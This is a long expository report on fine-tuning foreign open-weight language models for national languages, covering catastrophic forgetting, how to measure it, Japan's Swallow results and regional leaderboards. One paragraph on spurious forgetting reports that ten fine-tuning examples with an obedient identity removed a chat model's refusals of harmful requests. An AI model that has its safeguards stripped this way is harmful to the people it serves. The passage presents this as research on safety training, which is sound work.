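# Capability loss from localizing foreign AI models, and whether it limits how far their values are changed

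## How a foreign model is localized, and the argument about its cost

Localization means further training an existing language model to handle the languages and knowledge of one country or region. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models or train them further. The model a localization project starts from, called the base model, usually comes from abroad. Japan's Swallow models and the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages were built this way.

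The extra training can damage the base model's skills, such as English, reasoning and coding. One explanation of why localized models might keep the outlook of their foreign originals is that developers fear this damage, so they change the models' values only lightly.

### Why adapt a foreign model

Training a large model from scratch is beyond most countries. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) cites 39.3 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 family (a GPU is the chip that does the training). Drayson made Jupiter-N by adapting an open NVIDIA model to the Welsh language and British customs. This training took 74 GPU-hours, or 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight somewhat newer GPUs.

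Training text in the local language is also scarce. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about nine times as many web pages in English as in Japanese, and Japanese has more text than most languages. A base model has already been trained on the English text, and some of what it learned carries over to Japanese. The Swallow models, which this team adapted from Llama 2, scored on average 8 to 17 points higher on Japanese tasks than models that other Japanese groups had trained from scratch.

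A country could instead pay for a foreign commercial service, but the usual objection is that this makes it dependent on the provider. Drayson lists risks to data sovereignty, national security and cultural representation when a few jurisdictions control the models. An open model can run on domestic machines, where its maker cannot switch it off. The same reasoning appeals to companies. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. It puts the GPU cost of the larger model's final training run below $450,000, a small fraction of the roughly $40 million cost of the whole development.

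Some groups present their own foundation model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports one that matches models with 14 to 27 billion weights in both languages while using only 3 billion weights per token. But German has far more text online than Welsh or Khmer.

### From tokenizer to system prompt

Suppose a national laboratory wants an assistant in its own language. It starts from an open model that has only been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word in mostly English text.

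A team localizing a model first has to decide what to do about the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words or single bytes) and matches each to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary made for English handles other scripts badly. Llama 2, for example, splits the Japanese character for cat, 猫, into three byte tokens, none of which means anything alone. The model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a language split into more tokens takes more computation to train on and to use. For their Swallow model, Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese pieces to Llama 2's vocabulary, for a total of 43,176, and cut the token count of their Japanese corpus by 56.2%. Each new token needs a vector, the row of numbers that represents it inside the model, and the team started each one at the average of the vectors of the old fragments. The new tokens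 mainly improve efficiency. A version of Swallow without them did about as well on most tasks and somewhat better at summarizing.

The next step is continued pretraining (CPT). The laboratory resumes next-word training, now on text mostly in its own language, and the model picks up grammar, idiom and local facts. Fujii and colleagues trained Swallow on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. Chen and colleagues used 200 billion to teach a model professional knowledge rather than a language. Training on this scale changes most of the model's weights and makes a localization heavy. Laboratories may also be tempted to keep training, since Swallow's Japanese scores rose fastest over the first 20 billion tokens but were still climbing at 100 billion.

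At this point the model continues text well but answers requests badly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example prompts and the answers it should give. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) used 340,000 examples for a Thai assistant: 200,000 general ones in English, 100,000 on using software tools and only 40,000 in Thai. It then used distillation on 160,000 examples, in which the new model writes some of the answers itself and a stronger model corrects it at every token. For a model with 8 billion weights, the whole procedure took about two days on eight GPUs.

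Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) determines the form of a model's answers and apparently much of their stance. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models acquire values after pretraining. It found that SFT aligns a model's stances with those in the example answers, and that these stances persist through later stages of training.

In preference training, the laboratory gives the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one in each pair. Public datasets typically hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. The most common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. A laboratory may use this stage to adjust opinions, tone and refusals, but the result depends heavily on the pairs. According to *Value Drifts*, widely used preference datasets hardly move a model's values, because the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same ones. Synthetic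 pairs whose answers differed widely in values did override the values SFT had set.

The last layer is the system prompt, an instruction that the operator places before every conversation. It requires no training data and doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can write one in an afternoon, and removing it restores the trained behaviour immediately.

A model's answers about its identity illustrate the difference between prompting and training. Fine-tuned models often misstate who made them because the old identity is still in the weights. Drayson wrote Jupiter-N's name and origin into a system prompt, used it to generate about 2,000 answers about identity, and deleted the prompt from the examples before training on them. The aim was for the model to give its own name without a prompt. The inherited name is a small example of a base-model default, a trait the localized model shows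 because its base model had it.

Real projects skip and reorder these stages. Drayson began with a model that NVIDIA had already tuned for chat, did no CPT, and trained a small set of added weights on about 116,000 examples. Chen and colleagues also began with chat-tuned models, but changed the values first, ran CPT second and did the rest of the preference training afterwards. The starting point matters because a chat-tuned model has more capabilities to lose than one fresh from pretraining.

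### Why new text overwrites old skills

A model uses the same weights for English grammar, arithmetic and Thai spelling. Training measures the error on the current batch of text and adjusts every trainable weight slightly to reduce that error. If the batch is Thai news, the calculation does not account for how the adjustment affects the model's ability to write Python or do long division.

A line of algebra makes this exact. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the size of a training step, and $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ for the error on the new text and on the old kind of text. One step of plain gradient descent is

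$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

and, for a small step, it changes the old error by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases its error fastest. When the two gradients roughly agree, their product is positive and the old skill improves along with the new one, so practice at Thai arithmetic might help English arithmetic. When they conflict, the old error rises. A single step has almost no effect, but CPT takes tens of thousands of steps. Replay mixes old-style text into the new data so that each update also takes the old error into account.

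Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, a name from experiments on small networks in the late 1980s. For today's large models, "catastrophic" is often too strong. Chen and colleagues describe a slow erosion of particular capabilities, which is harder to notice than a collapse. For example, after CPT on sequences of 8,192 tokens, their model had lost some of its ability to handle much longer documents, though later steps largely restored it.

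Capability loss depends on the kind of training as well as the amount. Chen and colleagues use the learning rate (the $\eta$ above) multiplied by the number of tokens as a rough index of how far CPT moves the weights, and by that index heavy localization is an extreme case. But they also found that SFT could quickly degrade general skills, even with a broad mixture of examples and far less data than CPT. DPO did much less damage, so they dropped SFT as a separate stage.

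### The argument in five premises

A value intervention is any step meant to change what a model endorses, refuses or treats as normal. It is shallow if it consists of a prompt or a little tuning and leaves most of the base model's defaults in place.

1. Heavy localization damages the base model's English, reasoning and coding.
2. Developers cannot avoid the damage cheaply.
3. Changing values deeply needs the same kind of training as heavy localization, and so carries the same cost.
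4. Developers therefore keep value interventions shallow.
5. Base-model defaults therefore survive in the localized model.

The argument's conclusion could be true even if its reasoning is wrong. A foreign model's defaults might survive localization because nobody tried to change them, or because nobody had the data to do so. If fear of capability loss is the cause, better training methods should lead developers to change the model's values further. Otherwise, better methods will make little difference.

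Premise 1 is the easiest to check. The check is to run the same English, mathematics and coding tests before and after localization, under the same settings. Drops in scores that exceed the noise, recur across teams and grow with the amount of new text would support the premise, while flat scores after 100 billion tokens would count against it. Comparisons with other developers' models are much weaker evidence. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai observe that locally adapted base models often lag behind the leading models in following instructions and using tools. Forgetting could cause this gap, but so could a small post-training budget, and only the base model's scores from before localization can separate the two causes.

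Premise 2 depends on the word "cheaply", which can refer to money, staff time or local skill that the developer gives up. If every method that protects English does so by teaching less Thai, the premise holds. Chen and colleagues found this trade-off when they tried lower learning rates, shorter training and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. Each method reduced the general losses but weakened the new professional knowledge to a similar extent. They then averaged the trained weights with the earlier ones and recovered most of what the model had lost, without limiting the training. This one team's results are therefore evidence for and against the premise, and a fair test needs to measure both the local gain and the English loss for each method.

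The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which combines two kinds of capability loss that may have little to do with each other. One is forgetting caused by a new language. The other is the alignment tax, the loss caused by training a model to follow values or safety rules. The premise would be supported if deeper value changes caused greater capability loss even when no new language was involved, or if value changes faded unless developers trained at the scale of CPT. Evidence against it would be a small intervention that changed a model's values deeply and left its existing skills intact.

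The Thomson project produced a result of this second kind. Before any CPT, Chen and colleagues shifted the stances of two Qwen models with a small edit to the weights and a short round of preference training. Scores on their test of geopolitically contested topics rose by roughly 75 points out of 100, while the average over 18 capability tests changed by no more than a point. How much this weakens premise 3 depends on what "deeply" means, since a new stance on disputed territory is a narrower change than a new sense of what is normal in family life or religion. The test covered one family of topics, language models graded the answers, and the experiment ran with reasoning switched off.

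Premise 4 is a claim about developers' motives, so test scores cannot settle it. The best evidence for it would be developers saying that they held back on changing values to protect capability, or internal trials in which a team discarded a stronger value intervention after English scores fell. A small amount of value data is weak evidence on its own. In Jupiter-N, the 1,410 examples on British culture make up about 0.2% of the training tokens, which is consistent with the premise, but several other explanations fit equally well. One is that such projects have little computing power and expertise, as Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai stress. The findings of *Value Drifts* suggest another, that a team using a popular preference dataset will get a shallow result without intending to.

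The natural test of premise 5 is to ask the localized model, its base model and an unrelated model the same value questions in the local language. If the localized model's answers match its base's much more often than the unrelated model's, the base's defaults have survived. But many of the training answers come from another model, which complicates the test. Alibaba's Qwen wrote the answers in both Jupiter-N's British culture data and the new Thai examples for Typhoon-S, so a foreign stance in these models may come from Qwen rather than the base.

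Even if the finished model's stance clearly matched the base model's, that would not show which training stage preserved it. Each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so testing only the finished model cannot separate their effects. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training along five different paths, some of which apply the same stages in a different order. For a national model, the nearest equivalent would be to save a copy after each stage and ask every copy the same value questions.

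## What counts as forgetting and how it is measured

A lower English score after localization doesn't always mean that the model has forgotten something. It may have lost the skill, or it may still have it but fail to use it on the usual prompt. It may give the right answer in the wrong language, or in a format that the scoring program can't read. The scores before and after localization may also differ only by chance. Some of these explanations are much less serious than others, since a developer might fix a format problem in a day. It makes sense to rule out the less serious explanations first.

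### Differences due to chance

A test is a sample of questions, and another sample of equal difficulty would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On a 250-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.2 points. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) reports that one of Japan's Swallow models lost 0.8 points on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, during CPT. That is a difference of two answers, too few to show whether the model got worse at arithmetic.

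Because both models answer the same questions, they can be compared more precisely question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the base model gets right, $c$ the number that only the localized model gets right, and $n$ the total number of questions. The score changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. If the localized model loses 16 correct answers and gains 14, and its score therefore falls by 0.8 points, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% range runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3.5. A tiny fall on a small test is therefore also poor evidence that the model kept the skill.

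The same Swallow model lost 14.0 points on JHumanEval, the Japanese version of a coding test with 164 problems. Even without matching answers problem by problem, the standard error of that difference is only about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model also differ. Running every question several times helps, but repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for this repetition. Its reanalysis of one public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. A team that runs 20 tests should also expect about one to cross the usual 5% threshold even if nothing has changed.

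Some evaluators have become more careful about measuring the uncertainty in their scores. SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, originally came without error bars. In *SEA-HELM*, Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) explain that they ran each model once at temperature 0, so that it always picked the likeliest next token. This removes randomness from the model's answers, but the score still depends on which questions happen to be in the test. AI Singapore (2026) used an updated version to test its SEA-LION v4.8 models, with eight runs per model. It also recalculated each task's score on 2,000 random redraws of the prompts to get a 95% interval.

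### Wrong language or wrong format

A model that has just been trained on billions of tokens of Thai might answer an English question in Thai. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, where a model answers in English when asked in another language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B often switched into unintended languages, mostly English, while a version tuned on multilingual instructions almost never did.

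A language-identification program run over the answers can detect this. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) describes two common measures. The line pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. The word pass rate, for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, is the share of those passing answers that contain no stray English words. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) assigns a language to each token based on its character codes. That should work well for telling Thai from English but badly for telling Indonesian from English, since Indonesian and English use the same letters.

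Some tests score models partly on whether they answer in the right language. SEA-HELM's instruction-following test multiplies accuracy by the share of answers in the right language, so a model with 80% accuracy that used the right language 90% of the time would score 72. The combined score is reasonable for ranking models, but a team looking for forgetting needs the two numbers separately.

Using another model as the grader doesn't solve the problem. The Swallow team told GPT-4o to mark down answers that were not in Japanese, but it still gave some English answers high scores. So the team measured what share of the characters in the answers were Japanese. The share was about 72% for its own model, close to the 70% the team considered appropriate for a test that includes code, and around 62% for the GPT models.

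Formatting errors can lower a score just as easily. SEA-HELM requires a tag in front of each answer ("Jawaban" in Indonesian) and counts an answer without the tag as no answer. To check whether missing tags explain a drop in score, a team can count them before and after localization and regrade the untagged answers by hand.

Another option is to skip written answers and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. But this can hide faults. The first version of Korea's Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard scored models this way, and *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows written answers from one of the top models on that version, with awkward phrases, stray symbols and inconsistent language.

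### Hidden skills and lost skills

Even if the fall in scores is real and the answers are in the right language and format, the skill may still be in the weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this case and devised a test for it in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it facts about 20,000 more people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

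The team then took copies of the model saved during training, retrained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was a failure to use knowledge the model still had.

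Zheng and colleagues found something similar with safety training. Training Llama 2's chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its score on a test of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This result is harder to interpret because refusing is a simple habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.

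The same worry applies to English skills. Retraining on half of a set of arithmetic problems also teaches arithmetic, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the skill was there all along. To control for this, researchers could give the same brief training to a similar model that never had the skill, and count only the recovery that exceeds that model's gain. A check that takes less compute is to add a few worked examples to the prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so if the score recovers, most of the skill was probably still there.

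In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied why knowledge becomes hidden. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly and permanently declined.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which each fact $i$ has a key, the vector that the model uses to look it up:

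$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The part $\mu$ is the same for all facts, $e_i$ belongs to one fact alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. When training starts on the new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ changes at approximately the rate

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $a$, so all the old facts move together. The shift favours the new answers and drowns out those of A, but it barely changes how the old facts differ from one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift begins to get in their way as well, and further training largely reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact add up, and these cause the lasting loss.

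A Thai corpus could plausibly cause this kind of shift, since nearly all of its correct next tokens are Thai. The shift would probably not reverse on its own. Palit and colleagues saw recovery in a pretrained language model only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers, whereas the first half of a Thai sentence is a strong clue that the rest will be in Thai.

A single score at the end of training can't distinguish a temporary collapse from slow erosion. Testing copies of the model saved during training shows how performance declined over time. A sudden drop in the first few hundred steps suggests that skills are hidden, and a steady decline over billions of tokens suggests that they are lost, but only a recovery test can confirm either.

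### What a fair English regression test holds constant

In early 2025 the Swallow team tested several Llama and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained to imitate that larger Chinese reasoning model. The distilled models scored up to 30 points too low on some tasks. The team's standard prompts included worked examples, but DeepSeek-R1 is designed to receive the question alone. The team did not want to change its method for particular models or mislead readers about these ones, so it did not publish the scores.

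The old method also hurt reasoning models in other ways. It prompted for only the answer, which left no room for a thinking trace (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer), and it omitted the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where each message begins and ends. In August 2025, Swallow LLM introduced a second version of its leaderboard with new rules for chat-tuned models. The new prompts use the chat template and normally contain no worked examples. The model can write out its reasoning, and the program grades only the final answer.

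The 30 points came entirely from the testing conditions, because the models' weights hadn't changed. A team that localized such a model and tested it in the old way could have mistaken the same gap for severe forgetting. Giving the original and localized models the same prompt is necessary, but it isn't enough if the prompt suits only one of them. The safest design tests both models under both sets of conditions and compares them within each. If the localized model falls behind only when the prompt contains worked examples, it has become sensitive to the prompt and has probably not lost the skill.

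The test also has to start from the right checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Llama 3.3 Swallow began as Meta's chat-tuned Llama 3.3, so its "before" score has to come from that model, not a pretrained one. The smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model began as the pretrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but after training AI Singapore merged it with another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The report gives two starting scores in Southeast Asian languages, 46.06 and 46.89, because one belongs to Lightning and the other to the chat-tuned Nano. Comparing the final model with either one doesn't isolate the effect of continued pretraining (CPT). To do that, the pretrained Nano would have to be tested before and after CPT with the same prompts. SEA-HELM gives pretrained models five worked examples and chat-tuned models none, so comparing a model of each type changes the prompt as well as the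 training.

The decoding method (the rule for choosing each next token), any limit on answer length, and the depth of reasoning should also stay the same. The Swallow team ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its medium reasoning setting because the model sometimes stopped before it had finished at the highest one.

Even in a well-run test, a loss can look larger or smaller depending on whether a team reports it in points or as a percentage of the original score. Llama 3.3 Swallow lost 14.0 points on JHumanEval, which took it to about 60, a relative fall of 19%. In a smaller experiment by the same team, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights fell from 33.1 to 23.9 on the same test. This smaller model lost fewer points (9.2) but a larger share of its original score (28%).

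Guessing further complicates the measurement of a loss. On a four-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25. A fall from 35 to 30 is a loss of 5 points, or 14% of the original score, but it is also half of the model's advantage over guessing. SEA-HELM adjusts for this by rescaling its scores so that random guessing counts as zero. The simplest remedy is to publish the raw scores from before and after, along with the score for guessing, so that readers can calculate the rest.

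### What national leaderboards can show

The Swallow leaderboard is the most useful of the national leaderboards for detecting forgetting. Version 2 launched with six Japanese and six English tests, including matched pairs in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and university-level exams. A localized model that scores lower only on the English test in a pair has probably lost some of its English, while one that scores lower on both tests has more likely lost some of its ability in science or mathematics.

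The Swallow Project also lists many base models next to their localized versions. For the models it built on Alibaba's Qwen3, it lists separate versions after CPT, after SFT and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), so an outsider can see at which stage an English score fell. Some tests are small, however. One Japanese mathematics test has 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The team also sometimes replaces tests, so averages from different dates are not comparable.

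SEA-HELM began with five languages and now covers seven: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its overall score is an average across them. The SEA-LION v4.8 report, from September 2026, gives scores for these seven languages but not for English. AI Singapore included English reasoning, mathematics and code in the training data partly to preserve those skills, but its published results can't show whether that worked, because reasoning scores could rise in Tamil while falling in English.

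Korea's Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2 also doesn't measure performance in other languages, since its nine tests are all for Korean. Kim and colleagues keep the questions private, which prevents developers from training on them but also means outsiders can't inspect them.

India's best-known effort, *Indic LLM-Arena*, ranks models on language, context and safety. It is run by AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Users type a prompt in an Indian language, or in a mixture such as Hinglish, and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, according to Open Source For You's *AI4Bharat Launches Indic LLM Arena For Indian AI Models*. The votes show which answers users prefer, but there is no fixed set of questions for comparing a model before and after localization. AI4Bharat is also preparing a conventional set of tests, which Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* described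 in July 2026 as coming soon.

OpenThai's *Thai AI Leaderboard* handles noise well by counting two models as tied when the gap between them is within the measured noise. But OpenThai builds some of the models it ranks and describes the results as a self-evaluation.

Few of these leaderboards test values. The Swallow leaderboard lists no such test. SEA-HELM comes closer with KALAHI, 150 prompts about situations Filipinos face in daily life, written with help from native speakers. Models originally chose among prepared responses. In the updated version they write their own, and another model grades how culturally appropriate those responses are. KALAHI partly measures what a model treats as normal, but only for the Philippines.

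SEA-HELM's safety tests mostly measure whether a model can recognize harmful text. The original task was to label texts as clean, abusive or hateful (AI Singapore, 2025). The suite now includes a test from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues) that was written for the region and covers concerns such as sensitive political speech and local misinformation. A model could learn to label such texts correctly without changing the opinions it gives when asked.

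Susanto and colleagues chose not to compare models with the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They argue that outsiders largely choose the topics of such surveys, which may miss what a community cares about. That is a fair criticism of using surveys to describe a culture, but finding a foreign model's defaults requires a common set of questions about values, which a survey provides for many countries at once.

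The Korean leaderboard is the only one of the five with a separate score for values. This score is based on 4,000 questions on social values from *KorNAT* (2024), a test developed through a government-hosted dataset project. Kim and colleagues found that it had almost no correlation, or a weakly negative one, with the leaderboard's other scores. A model's results in mathematics or Korean knowledge are therefore very poor predictors of whether it shares Korean social values.

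## Japan's Swallow models, from Llama 2 to Qwen3

Japan's Swallow team has probably published the longest record by a single group of how localization affected its own models. The team, led by Naoaki Okazaki, works at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Since December 2023 it has adapted models from Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI to Japanese, and it has usually also reported how this affected their English.

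The Swallow models are useful for the argument's first two premises because one team kept training models in Japanese while its methods changed. The English score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by 5 points in 2023, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model fell by 0.6 a year later.

The table shows how much each base model's average score changed, in points out of 100, after continued pretraining (CPT). The Llama 2 figures come from Fujii and colleagues and the rest from the team's release notes. The tests changed over the years, so rows from different years are only roughly comparable. For the 2026 models, the table gives individual results that also reflect the training after CPT. B stands for billion, and a dash marks a missing figure.

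| Base model | Swallow release | New tokens | Data mix | Change in Japanese | Change in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Dec 2023 | about 100B | 90% Japanese, 10% English | +7.4 | −5.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dec 2023 | about 100B | same | +6.7 | −4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Dec 2023 | about 100B | same | +7.0 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | mid-2024 | — | — | +2.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Oct 2024 | — | Japanese, English, code | +5.5 | −0.6 |
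| Llama 3.1 70B | Oct 2024 | — | Japanese, English, code | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mar 2025 | — | Japanese, English, mathematics, rewritten code | +2.8 | — |
| Gemma 2 2B | May 2025 | — | much as for Llama 3.3 | +7.3 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | May 2025 | — | same | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | May 2025 | — | same | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Feb 2026 | about 200B | 45% Japanese web text, 20% English, 20% mathematics and code, 15% worked reasoning | knowledge of Japan +4.6 | average below Alibaba's own version |
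| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Feb 2026 | about 200B | same | knowledge of Japan +3.6 | average below Alibaba's own version |
| Qwen3 32B | Feb 2026 | about 200B | same | knowledge of Japan +3.9 | above Alibaba's own version on many tests |
| gpt-oss-20b | Feb 2026 | about 400B | same | knowledge of Japan +13.0 | competition mathematics +23.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Feb 2026 | about 400B | same | knowledge of Japan +11.4 | competition mathematics +15.0, graduate-level science −8.6 |

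### The English that Llama 2 lost

Only a tenth of the training text for the first Swallow models was English, split evenly between web text and scientific papers. Fujii and colleagues included English to limit forgetting, but they chose its share based only on Japanese scores. They trained one model on equal parts Japanese and English and another on a 9:1 mix, for about 20 billion tokens each, and the 9:1 model did slightly better in Japanese. The losses that followed therefore occurred with only a modest effort to protect English.

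At 7B, the English average fell from 49.0 to 44.0, and at 70B it fell from 62.7 to 60.4. The 7B model could still read English about as well as before, but it recalled fewer facts. Almost half of its fall came from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where its score dropped from 62.7 to 48.4. On SQuAD2, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, the score fell by only 0.8 points.

Chance can't explain the TriviaQA result, since the test has almost 18,000 questions. A misunderstanding of the task is also unlikely, because every English prompt contained eight worked examples. But some of the other drops mean very little. The 70B model's 0.6-point drop on OpenBookQA, for example, is three answers out of 500.

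The results for arithmetic were different. The 70B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, fell from 52.8 to 48.7. On MGSM, which uses some of the same problems in Japanese, its score rose from 35.6 to 48.4, almost closing the gap between the two languages. The model would hardly have gained 13 points in Japanese if it had become worse at arithmetic, so the English loss probably had more to do with the language than with the mathematics.

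Translation showed a similar split, with all three models getting better at translating into Japanese and worse at translating into English. In a separate experiment, the team found a fairly simple remedy for the decline. Adding about 22 million pairs of matching Japanese and English sentences to the training text raised scores for translation into English by 14 to 51%, with no consistent effect on other tasks.

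Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* later reported larger English losses for the same Llama 2 models, 6.1 points at 7B and 2.7 at 70B, apparently because it averaged nine English tests instead of the original six. The nine include MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many subjects, and HumanEval, the English original of the coding test JHumanEval. If they also include the original six with unchanged scores, scores on the three new tests must have fallen by an average of about 8 points at 7B and 3 to 4 points at 70B. In that case, the original set missed some of the largest losses because it contained no coding tests.

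### Protecting English in Llama 3.1

By October 2024, the team was trying to keep the base model's English skills, largely for the sake of its Japanese. Swallow LLM explains that skills in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding carry over well from English, so a model that loses them in English is likely to be worse at them in Japanese too.

The team tried different mixes of Japanese text, English web text and code on the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to find a good balance between Japanese and English performance. The resulting model gained 5.5 points in Japanese and lost 0.6 in English, whereas the original 7B model lost 6.1 in English on a similar set of tests. The new mix is one likely reason for the smaller English loss, but the base model was also different and the Japanese text was better, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mix contributed.

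The new approach raised the 70B model's English average by 1.5 points, while the previous version, built on Llama 3 70B, had lost 1.6. But the later base model started lower in English (67.5 against 69.1), so it had more room to improve, and CPT only brought it to about the level where Llama 3 began.

The team was disappointed that Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B averaged 59.32 in Japanese, no better than its predecessor's 59.34. Swallow LLM suspects that the effort to maintain English held Japanese back. If that's right, it supports premise 2, because protecting English would have reduced how much Japanese the model learned from the training.

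But the team's results only weakly support this suspicion. Llama 3 gained 2.5 points in Japanese while losing English, and Llama 3.1 gained 2.7 while improving its English, so protecting English did not shrink the Japanese gain. The suspicion could still be correct, because the team had built its new Japanese corpus from about four times as many web pages and selected the most educational ones, and could reasonably have expected a larger gain. Settling the question would require training the same 70B model on two data mixes and comparing both languages. The closest evidence is the small 2023 trial, in which five times as much English lowered Japanese scores only slightly.

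### Larger models lose less

The Gemma 2 models give the cleanest comparison of sizes, because Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) reports adapting Google's 2B, 9B and 27B models with largely the same recipe. English performance fell by 1.3 points in the 2B model and 0.2 in the 9B, and rose by 1.0 in the 27B. The Swallow team comments that it's understandably hard for a model as small as the 2B to keep all of its original abilities while learning so much Japanese.

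The Llama 2 models seem to show the same pattern, but I would not put much weight on them without correcting for learning rate, which was half as high for the 70B model as for the other two. CPT therefore moved the 70B model's weights only half as far, by the index that Chen and colleagues use (learning rate multiplied by tokens). The 7B and 13B models shared a learning rate, and their English scores fell by almost the same amount, 5.0 and 4.8 points. The lower learning rate might explain much of the 70B model's advantage.

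The Gemma results are also hard to interpret, because the smaller models improved more in Japanese and may have changed more overall. Even so, the largest model in every family kept its English best. This is a disadvantage for countries with little computing power, which are the most likely to adapt small models.

Trials on a small model can also mislead a team about a large one. After the Llama 3.1 result, the Swallow team concluded that it might need to adjust the mix to the size of the model. With Llama 3.3, computer-generated training text that had worked well in 8B trials made the training error jump repeatedly at 70B. The jumps stopped after the team removed documents with long runs of repeated characters, which made up a few in every 100,000.

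### Coding and the quality of the training data

Coding has been the hardest skill to keep. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Swallow LLM trained Llama 3 8B on 50 billion tokens of Japanese web text and Wikipedia, with no separate English or code data. The model's score on JHumanEval, a coding test, fell from 33.1 to 23.9. Its score on NIILC, a set of Japanese factual questions, rose from 40.0 to 56.3, and its Japanese arithmetic score barely changed (33.2 to 32.8).

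A fall of 9.2 points on 164 problems could be partly luck, but the team repeated the experiment with other selections of Japanese text. Three further runs scored between 24.8 and 27.6, and three runs from the preparation of Llama 3.1 Swallow scored between 22.3 and 24.1. Better Japanese text improved some skills. Arithmetic, for instance, rose to 40.4 with educational pages that a model had rewritten as questions and answers. Coding stayed below the base model's level in every run, presumably because the Japanese text contained very little code.

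Llama 3.3 Swallow still lost coding ability even after the team added code to its training data. The team first used public Python code that it had filtered for quality, and the model's JHumanEval score fell by more than 20 points. The team then had a language model rewrite the code, which reduced the drop to 14.0 points.

Training on code can make a model worse at coding. A likely explanation is that Llama 3.3 already wrote better code than many of the people whose code was in the training data. Next-word training teaches a model to imitate its data, including the code's confusing names, missing parts and slow methods.

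Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, describe how they turned public code into a dataset called SwallowCode. They began with about 41 million Python samples and processed them in four steps:

1. They discarded samples that Python could not compile, which left about 37 million.
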